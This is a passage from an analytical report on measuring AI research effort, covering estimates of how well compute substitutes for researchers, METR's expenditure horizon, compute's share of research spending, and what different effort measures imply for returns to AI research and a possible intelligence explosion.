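Spending shares are a reliable guide for modest changes. Over several years, compute might grow tenfold while staff only doubles, and then the answer depends on whether chips can do the work of people. Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$E = \left(aK^\rho + (1-a)L^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $E$ is effort, $K$ is compute and $L$ is the number of researchers, with $K$ and $L$ measured relative to a starting year. The weight $a$ is between 0 and 1 and equals compute's share of spending in that year, if the laboratory spends efficiently. The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is $1/(1-\rho)$. If it is above 1, they substitute easily for each other. If it is below 1, they are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If it is 1, which means $\rho$ is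 zero, the formula becomes $K^aL^{1-a}$.

The table gives the results when compute rises tenfold and staff doubles.

| Elasticity | $\rho$ | Growth in effort, $a$ = 0.5 | Growth in effort, $a$ = 0.75 | Compute's share of spending afterwards, $a$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 0.5 | 5.2 times | 7.4 times | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 times | 6.7 times | 50% |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | −1 | 3.3 times | 5.0 times | 17% |
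| 0.2 (very poor substitution) | −4 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 0.2% |

With equal weights, easy substitution gives 5.2 times the effort and poor substitution gives 3.3 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited compute would raise effort only fourfold, because there would be too few people to use it. The weight can matter as much as the elasticity. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the result for poor substitution to 5.0, almost the same as for easy substitution with equal weights.

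We may be able to infer the elasticity from the last column. If compute and researchers are poor substitutes, a laboratory that already has many more chips than before gains little from buying more, so an efficient laboratory would spend a falling share of its budget on compute. A rising share would suggest that one can easily replace the other.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025) used this reasoning in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to make the first estimate of the elasticity for leading AI laboratories. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could greatly speed up progress without more chips. If compute and researchers are poor substitutes, a large number of these systems would soon run out of chips to test their ideas on.

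Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it did, which leads to the equation

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the price of a unit of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over these years, and the elasticity measures how strongly laboratories responded. Suppose the wage rises tenfold relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory would use about three times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would fall relative to its wage bill. At an elasticity of 2, it would use 100 times as much per employee and spend relatively more on compute.

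The data needed a good deal of guesswork:

- Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research.
- Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- Compute prices are cloud rents, adjusted for the speed of the chips each laboratory was probably using.
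- Research compute is simply a third of the compute for the models each laboratory trained that year. The ratio comes from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to every company and year.

The study compared each laboratory with itself over time, so lasting differences between laboratories don't affect the result. Using raw compute, it found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can very easily substitute for each other.

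They then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, written $F$ below. The equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln F + \text{constant.}$$

Researchers may be able to learn from experiments a thousandth of that size, which would let them run 1,000 times as many. Using smaller experiments doesn't change the estimate as long as the fraction stays the same. The elasticity in this version was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

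In the table, the first number in brackets is the usual standard error. The second, where Whitfill and Wu give one, also allows for their uncertainty about the data.

| Version of the analysis | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
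| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but this overstates how consistent the raw-compute version is. Its elasticity drops to 0.89 with the different compute prices, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards, the period that matters most here, is 1.49 with an error of more than 0.6, so it is compatible with either.

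The last row allows for the possibility that something else raised both pay and compute use. For example, researchers may have become better at using chips, which would raise their pay and lead laboratories to give them more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from skilled workers' wages in each laboratory's area. The results barely changed, although local wages were a rather weak predictor in the frontier-scale version.

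### Why the two versions disagree

Both versions start from the fact that laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. They differ in whether compute became cheaper or more expensive.

Raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but laboratories bought so much more of it that their spending on compute still rose relative to their spending on wages. Buyers behave this way when one input can easily replace another.

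Frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the cost of a run more than triples annually, rising faster than even AI researchers' pay. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to cheaper human effort, which suggests that human effort can't replace them.

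The growth of the laboratories gives some support to the frontier-scale version. OpenAI's total compute rose about 17-fold in two years, while its staff rose roughly fivefold, yet laboratories still urgently want more chips. If raw compute were the right unit and chips substituted poorly for researchers, OpenAI should by now have more chips than its researchers could use. So either chips substitute well for researchers, or experiments have grown so much that chips are still scarce.

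Whitfill and Wu note that the raw-compute version has better data. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change the estimated elasticity, yet the estimate changes completely. They lean towards the frontier-scale version, though they concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since both versions could be wrong.

The frontier-scale version also has a serious weakness. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so every laboratory has enough for exactly a third of a frontier-scale experiment in every year, and experiments per employee change only when headcount does. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation partly because the same training figures appear on both sides. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

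### Objections and replies

The analysis covers only four companies and has 27 observations, one for each company and year. The usual standard errors are unreliable with so few companies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this limitation, and also that most of the variation comes from one trend, the growth of training compute.

The fixed one-third ratio also gives implausible levels of compute spending. It implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost roughly $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors reply that an error of constant size would disappear into the constant term of the equation. That's correct, but the error would have to be unrelated to the change in prices, and nobody knows whether it is.

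Another objection is that the wage estimates may miss growth in equity pay. Employees at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, which have become far more valuable since 2017. Whitfill and Wu based many of their wage estimates on salaries, assuming that salaries always make up 40% of total pay. They argue that the exact percentage doesn't matter if it is constant, but it probably isn't, given how much stock awards have contributed to Anthropic's recent personnel costs. If total pay rose faster than they estimated, laboratories were responding to a larger change in relative prices, and the true elasticity for raw compute is lower than 2.58.

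Laboratories also pay different prices for compute. Anthropic got some of its compute through a partnership in which Amazon invested $4 billion, and large buyers get discounts that aren't included in published cloud prices. Whitfill and Wu cite Epoch AI's finding that renting and owning chips lead to similar cost estimates, but they agree that discounts could bias the result and would like data on those discounts.

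Rapid growth causes a similar problem for staff. A company that triples in size in a year has to train and manage the new staff, so each additional researcher costs more than their wage. The paper acknowledges that this could distort the estimate, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2024, and suggests adding the previous year's headcount to the equation as a partial remedy.

All of this casts doubt on the assumption that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, an efficient company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The authors replied with the best figures they had, which showed OpenAI spending $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute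 in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. The critic's ratio is more than three times OpenAI's, but this comparison relies on a guess about output and an incomplete account of spending.

Better algorithms also complicate the raw-compute version. If a new method halves the compute an experiment needs, compute has in effect become cheaper, even if the rent for a chip stays the same. The authors conceded that if this point is accepted, their raw-compute estimate is wrong, because they had understated how much cheaper compute was getting. In the frontier-scale version, the effect cancels out, since better algorithms help experiments and full training runs equally.

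Others have addressed the question without estimating the elasticity from laboratory data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists many reasons to expect easier substitution in AI research than economists have found in other fields. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. Neither establishes the elasticity's value, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

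### Compute that does a researcher's job

AI agents make a single elasticity even less suitable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so compute in their model only runs experiments. In 2026, compute also runs agents that write code and monitor training. A chip running an agent may replace a person quite easily, while the same chip running an experiment may be useless without someone to interpret the result.

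A sensible formula would therefore count agents' useful work in $L$ and keep only experiment compute in $K$. It would also need a way to compare an agent's work with a person's.

METR proposed a combined measure, the expenditure horizon, in July 2026. It compares how much people and an AI agent each improve the same piece of software for a given amount of money. Agents usually find some easy improvements quickly and then make less progress, whereas people keep going. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve equal improvements. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The measure counts human hours, the text an AI model reads and writes, and the chips for experiments in dollars, so it doesn't require choosing an elasticity.

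METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun mentioned earlier. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1% cut. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every improvement, then raised its estimates because they were too low for the six cases METR could check. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% cut, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

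METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 H100 chips. Chips accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. When METR repeated the measurements to rule out luck, it found that two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

These horizons are very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

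| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost could easily be more than $2,500. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported for a specific improvement. METR's figure also leaves out the academic research that inspired some of the improvements.

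METR's human figure also leaves out computing costs, although the agents' budgets include them. This makes little difference in the speedrun, where each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. At a leading laboratory, where compute takes most of the research budget, leaving it out would make human research look far cheaper than it is.

The method is more useful for comparing agents with people than for adding up effort. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, a speedup that would have cost about $3,750 in human labour, but METR allowed up to $10,000 for the run. Counting the run as $3,750 of effort would value it by its result, so the index would partly measure output. Using METR's actual spending instead would treat an inefficient agent as if it were productive. Actual spending is still the better measure of how hard people are searching, because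 failed attempts are part of the search.

### Compute's share of research spending

In their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan and colleagues propose a simpler statistic, the capital share of AI research spending:

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{all R\&D spending, including pay and compute}} \times 100$$

Anthropic's share was at least 61% in the first half of 2026, based on the earlier estimate of its development compute. Chan and colleagues think companies could easily calculate the figure because they already track research costs for budgets and taxes. They consider it only moderately sensitive because it reveals no specific techniques.

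Chan and colleagues intend the share as a sign of automation, but the earlier table suggests it could change for another reason. When compute grows faster than staff, the share rises if compute substitutes easily for researchers and falls if it substitutes poorly, even if AI does none of the researchers' work. They recommend reading the share alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its compute, which would at least distinguish spending on agents from spending on bigger training runs.

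The share can't measure effort by itself, because a laboratory that doubled both its researchers and its compute at constant prices would have the same share as before. It is useful in an index because it supplies the weights.

### What laboratories would have to disclose

A defensible index needs the quantity of each input, the price labs pay for it, and some evidence of how well one input can replace another. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. have each listed data that companies could collect, and most of this information is on one list or the other.

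| Disclosure | Use in the index | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff by team, role and seniority | Growth in human labour | Pay and performance data are sensitive |
| Compute for experiments, final training runs, internal agents and customers | Growth in experiment compute and agent labour | Competitors could learn how much a laboratory has and how well it uses it |
| Yearly research spending on people, experiments and agents | Weights for the inputs | Companies define research differently |
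| A price index for pay and compute | Separating price changes from real growth | No suitable index exists, so laboratories would have to make their own |
| Size of the largest training runs and of typical experiments | Choosing between raw compute and frontier-scale experiments | Many companies stopped publishing training compute in 2024 |
| Trials or surveys that vary staff and compute | The elasticity of substitution | Trials are expensive, and survey answers are subjective |

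To estimate the elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the results. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The last answer is a useful check, because a team twice the size may make less than twice the progress even when it has enough chips.

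Managers' answers to questions about doubling probably wouldn't be precise enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises effort by 46% at an elasticity of 2 and by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, and few managers could reliably tell these increases apart. With ten times the researchers, effort would rise 4.3-fold at an elasticity of 2 but only 1.8-fold at 0.5. Managers would have less experience with so large an increase, but even a rough answer could rule out one of the two elasticities.

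Laboratories may never publish their detailed compute figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of this information confidentially and release industry-wide totals. Analysts could use those totals to build an index of the whole field's effort without revealing any one company's share.

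## How does the choice of measure change conclusions about how hard progress is becoming?

The faster a measure of effort grows, the lower the returns to AI research appear. If AI software improves threefold a year, it is improving faster than OpenAI's development spending, which grew about 1.7-fold in 2025, but more slowly than the company's computing capacity, which has grown about fourfold a year. The two measures lead to opposite predictions about what would happen if AI systems took over the research.

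### The equation that links effort to progress

Most analyses use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* it takes this form:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the technology, $A$, which for AI usually stands for software efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the training compute, $A$ has tripled. $E$ is research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant that depends on the units.

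The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how much faster progress gets when more people do research at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. Research teams often duplicate each other's work, so $\lambda$ is probably below 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%.

The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the rate of progress by 29% at constant effort.

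Nobody can observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ directly, but their ratio is easy to calculate when growth is steady. Let $g_A$ be the growth rate of the technology and $g_E$ the growth rate of effort. On the right side of the equation, $E^\lambda$ grows at the rate $\lambda g_E$, while $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at the rate $\beta g_A$. The left side is constant, so these two must cancel:

$$\lambda g_E = \beta g_A, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

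Bloom and colleagues call $r$ the returns to research effort. Doubling all the research done so far doubles software efficiency if $r$ is 1 and quadruples it if $r$ is 2.

The growth rates here are continuous ones, so the calculation uses natural logarithms. With software improving threefold a year, effort that grows 1.7-fold gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.7} = \frac{1.10}{0.53} \approx 2.1$$

and effort that grows fourfold gives $1.10/1.39$, or about 0.8.

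Ideas are getting harder to find at both values of $r$, but at very different rates. To keep the same pace of progress while software improves tenfold, a laboratory would have to triple its research effort if $r$ is 2.1, and increase it about 18-fold if $r$ is 0.8.

### Why the threshold is one

The returns are above one whenever the technology has grown faster than the effort behind it. That would matter a great deal if AI systems did all the research. The amount of research would then depend on how efficiently a laboratory could run those systems, so effort would equal $cA$, where $c$ is a fixed stock of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

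$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and in the model $A$ becomes infinite in finite time. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each round of improvement helps less than the one before, and growth slows. People who expect an intelligence explosion from software alone are assuming that $r$ is above one.

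While people do most of the research, returns of one do not mark a threshold. A field with returns of 0.8 can improve threefold every year as long as its effort grows fourfold every year. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow even in a field with returns of 2.1.

An $r$ above one may also not be enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute for experiments accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If the number of AI researchers rose while experiment compute stayed fixed, only the remaining third would grow, so $r$ would have to exceed three.

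Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that Jones's equation puts no limit on how fast progress can go if enough researchers work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes, test them and build on the results. Trammell concludes that if $r$ is below one, automated research on fixed inputs won't produce explosive progress. If $r$ is above one, the outcome also depends on how quickly laboratories get better at dividing research among many workers.

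### How fast is software improving?

The threefold rate is an illustration and may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. The table shows what these rates imply for several measures of effort from earlier in the report.

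| Measure of effort | Growth per year | $r$ if software improves 2-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, Stanford HAI's count | 1.06 times | 11 | 18 | 38 | 64 |
| OpenAI's development spending | 1.7 times | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| OpenAI's total staff | 2.2 times | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI's development capacity | 3.2 times | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | 4 times | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

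At Ho's central estimate, $r$ is above one for every measure in the table, though its size varies with the measure. If software improves only two- or threefold a year, $r$ is above one for some measures and below one for others.

The paper count gives implausibly high returns of 18, which would mean that doubling all past research improved software about 260,000-fold. It is much more likely that the count misses most of the growth in effort.

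Measuring effort by the number of frontier-scale experiments would lead to the even stranger conclusion that ideas were getting easier to find. If the largest training runs grew fivefold in 2025, the number of such experiments that OpenAI could run fell. Software improved anyway, so $r$ would be negative.

Other estimates of software progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses what customers pay to run models, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms.

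That lower figure may be more relevant to the threshold, because the argument about automated research is about how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips. Ho and Whitfill note that training efficiency can be a proxy for this number only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

The tenfold rate probably also exaggerates what researchers achieved. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model's software about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that differences between their algorithms could explain such a large gain. Better training data probably accounts for much of it, and finding that data also takes research.

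Larger training runs probably account for another part. In the small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. A laboratory could therefore have quadrupled its measured gain by training with 30 times the compute, without any new ideas. Under Jones's equation, all of that increase would count as the result of research effort, so the estimated returns would be too high.

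### Published estimates

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the returns in five areas of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The measure of effort is the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

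The other four areas had much less data, with only one average rate of software progress each. The researchers compared that rate with the number of authors publishing on the subject. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data.

| Area | Measure of effort | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
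| Computer vision | Authors | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Authors | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and the median is above one in all four areas. Epoch AI states in its summary that none of these results is statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy is about 0.32.

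The table's estimate of returns is lower for chess research than for AI research, but the difference may come partly from how effort was measured. The AI estimates use author counts, which give the same weight to someone who runs a thousand experiments as to someone who runs one. If the number of experiments per author grew, effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true returns to AI research are lower than the estimates.

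Erdil and colleagues also warn against the shortcut used in the worked examples above, dividing one growth rate by another. In chess, where they could compare methods, it probably overstated the returns by a lot. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still takes its software returns of 1.25 from the same research, but allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter behind them.

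Ho and Whitfill provide the clearest demonstration of how much the effort series matters, because they used two of them for the same technology. Using the number of papers on natural language processing, they found returns for language models that were above one throughout the 90% interval. They then tried a combination of OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. They put compute growth at about 3.7-fold a year, staff growth at 2.3-fold and software progress at threefold, and gave compute a weight of 0.67. In logarithms, this gives

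$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Measuring effort by company resources instead of papers was enough to bring the estimate below one. With Ho's later estimate of tenfold software progress, the same calculation gives 2.0, which would still be below the three that automated researchers would need if experiment compute stayed fixed.

The weight given to compute also affects the result. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, set it at only 0.20, based on how US research organisations in general divide their income between pay and everything else. Using that weight raises Ho and Whitfill's figure from 0.96 to 1.17. A weight of 0.67 is more plausible for OpenAI, which spends most of its research budget on chips and so is poorly represented by an average of research organisations.

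Headcount has the opposite problem now that AI agents do some of the work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.7-fold a year. If software improves threefold a year, that gives returns of 1.1. If agents also doubled each person's output within a year, effort grew 5.4-fold and the returns were 0.65.

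### What happens when growth isn't steady

Dividing the two growth rates gives the right answer only if both are constant, and since 2022 they haven't been. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

The roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic mentioned earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

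When growth changes, the equation implies that progress takes time to catch up with effort:

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \lambda g_E - \beta g_A$$

If effort suddenly starts growing faster, the right side becomes positive and the rate of progress rises until the two terms balance again. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the true value of $r$ is one. Effort and software have both been doubling every year, and then effort begins to quadruple every year.

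| Time since effort sped up | Growth in effort | Growth in software | Apparent value of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 4 times | 2 times | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2.5 times | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 4 times | 3.0 times | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 4 times | 3.4 times | 0.89 |

After two years, someone would see software improving threefold while effort grew fourfold and conclude that the returns were 0.8. These are the same numbers as in the worked example at the start, but here the true returns are one. Estimates from a boom can therefore understate the returns to research. The size of the error depends on $\lambda$, which researchers have hardly been able to measure. Ho and Whitfill note that earlier estimates put $\lambda$ above one, which they consider unrealistic.

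The table assumes that researchers use new resources immediately, so actual results would lag even further behind. Companies have to install chips and train new staff, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell argues that more chips let a laboratory run more series of experiments in parallel but don't shorten any one series. After the experiments, the laboratory still has to train and release a model before outsiders can measure the improvement.

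A fixed delay between effort and progress changes the estimate only if the growth rate of effort has changed. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. Comparing threefold progress in 2025 with effort in the same year gives returns of 0.73, and comparing it with the previous year's effort gives 0.83. For OpenAI, a one-year delay matters much less than whether effort is measured by computing capacity or spending.

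### Whose effort counts?

All of these calculations treat effort as one quantity, but rival laboratories probably repeat many of each other's secret experiments, so adding their budgets counts some work twice. Trammell argues that a second paper describing the same algorithm adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles the output. Repeating an experiment can still catch mistakes.

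A constant share of duplicated work doesn't distort growth rates. If a third of all work is always redundant, total effort and distinct effort grow equally fast. But when the redundant share rises, total effort grows faster than distinct effort. In an extreme case, a field goes from two identical laboratories to five, all running the same experiments, and its combined budget grows 2.5-fold while the amount of distinct search stays the same.

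An analyst can account for duplicated work by counting every laboratory's full budget and using a lower $\lambda$, or by counting only distinct work and using a higher one. Counting only distinct work and also using the lower $\lambda$ would subtract the duplication twice.

Ideas spread between laboratories, which is a reason to count the effort of more than one. Researchers change employers and talk to friends at other companies, and laboratories work out each other's methods from public information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

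Ideas also move between subjects. Transformers rely on residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. This technique drew heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language-model papers would leave out.

If OpenAI's software benefits from other people's research, dividing its progress by OpenAI's effort alone gives the wrong answer. Ho and Whitfill think the correction would probably raise the estimated returns, because academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than companies'. Suppose half of the relevant effort starts in universities and grows 1.2-fold a year, while the half in laboratories grows fourfold. Total effort grows 2.6-fold in the first year, so threefold software progress implies returns of 1.15, compared with 0.8 if only laboratory effort is counted. In the second year, laboratories account for most of the total, and the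 implied returns fall to 0.91.

Ho and Whitfill also mention the counterargument that academic ideas may be much less useful to the leading companies, because it isn't clear that these ideas will work in very large models. Copying is also slow. A laboratory that knew a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

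### How many easy gains are left?

The more people have searched, the less likely they are to have overlooked something simple. Ho makes this argument about innovations that would greatly improve AI without larger training runs, asking why nobody has found them already if they are easy to find.

The argument is weaker if laboratories repeated each other's work. Suppose each attempt, a year's work by one team, has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular improvement. After 30 independent attempts, the chance that everyone has missed it is only 4%. If three laboratories each made the same ten attempts, and the repeats added nothing, the chance is 35%. The argument is also weaker if spending rose because of higher pay or chip prices, since that increase bought no additional attempts. Because companies keep results secret, an improvement one of them found long ago may still be an easy gain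 for its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that assistance counts as research effort, Anthropic was also putting in much more effort, so ideas could have been getting harder to find even as progress sped up.

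Past effort is also better evidence about some kinds of ideas than others. Small changes to a network's design take few resources to test, and thousands of academics and company researchers have had the chance to try them. Even with much duplication, they have probably found most of the simple ones that clearly improve small models.

Ideas that only work at large scale have had far fewer tests. Ho suggests that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, yet it became very valuable a few years later. Only a few companies can run experiments on the largest models, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough development compute for only about 37 training runs a year the size of GPT-4.5's. Easy gains could well remain among these ideas, despite the billions of dollars companies have spent.
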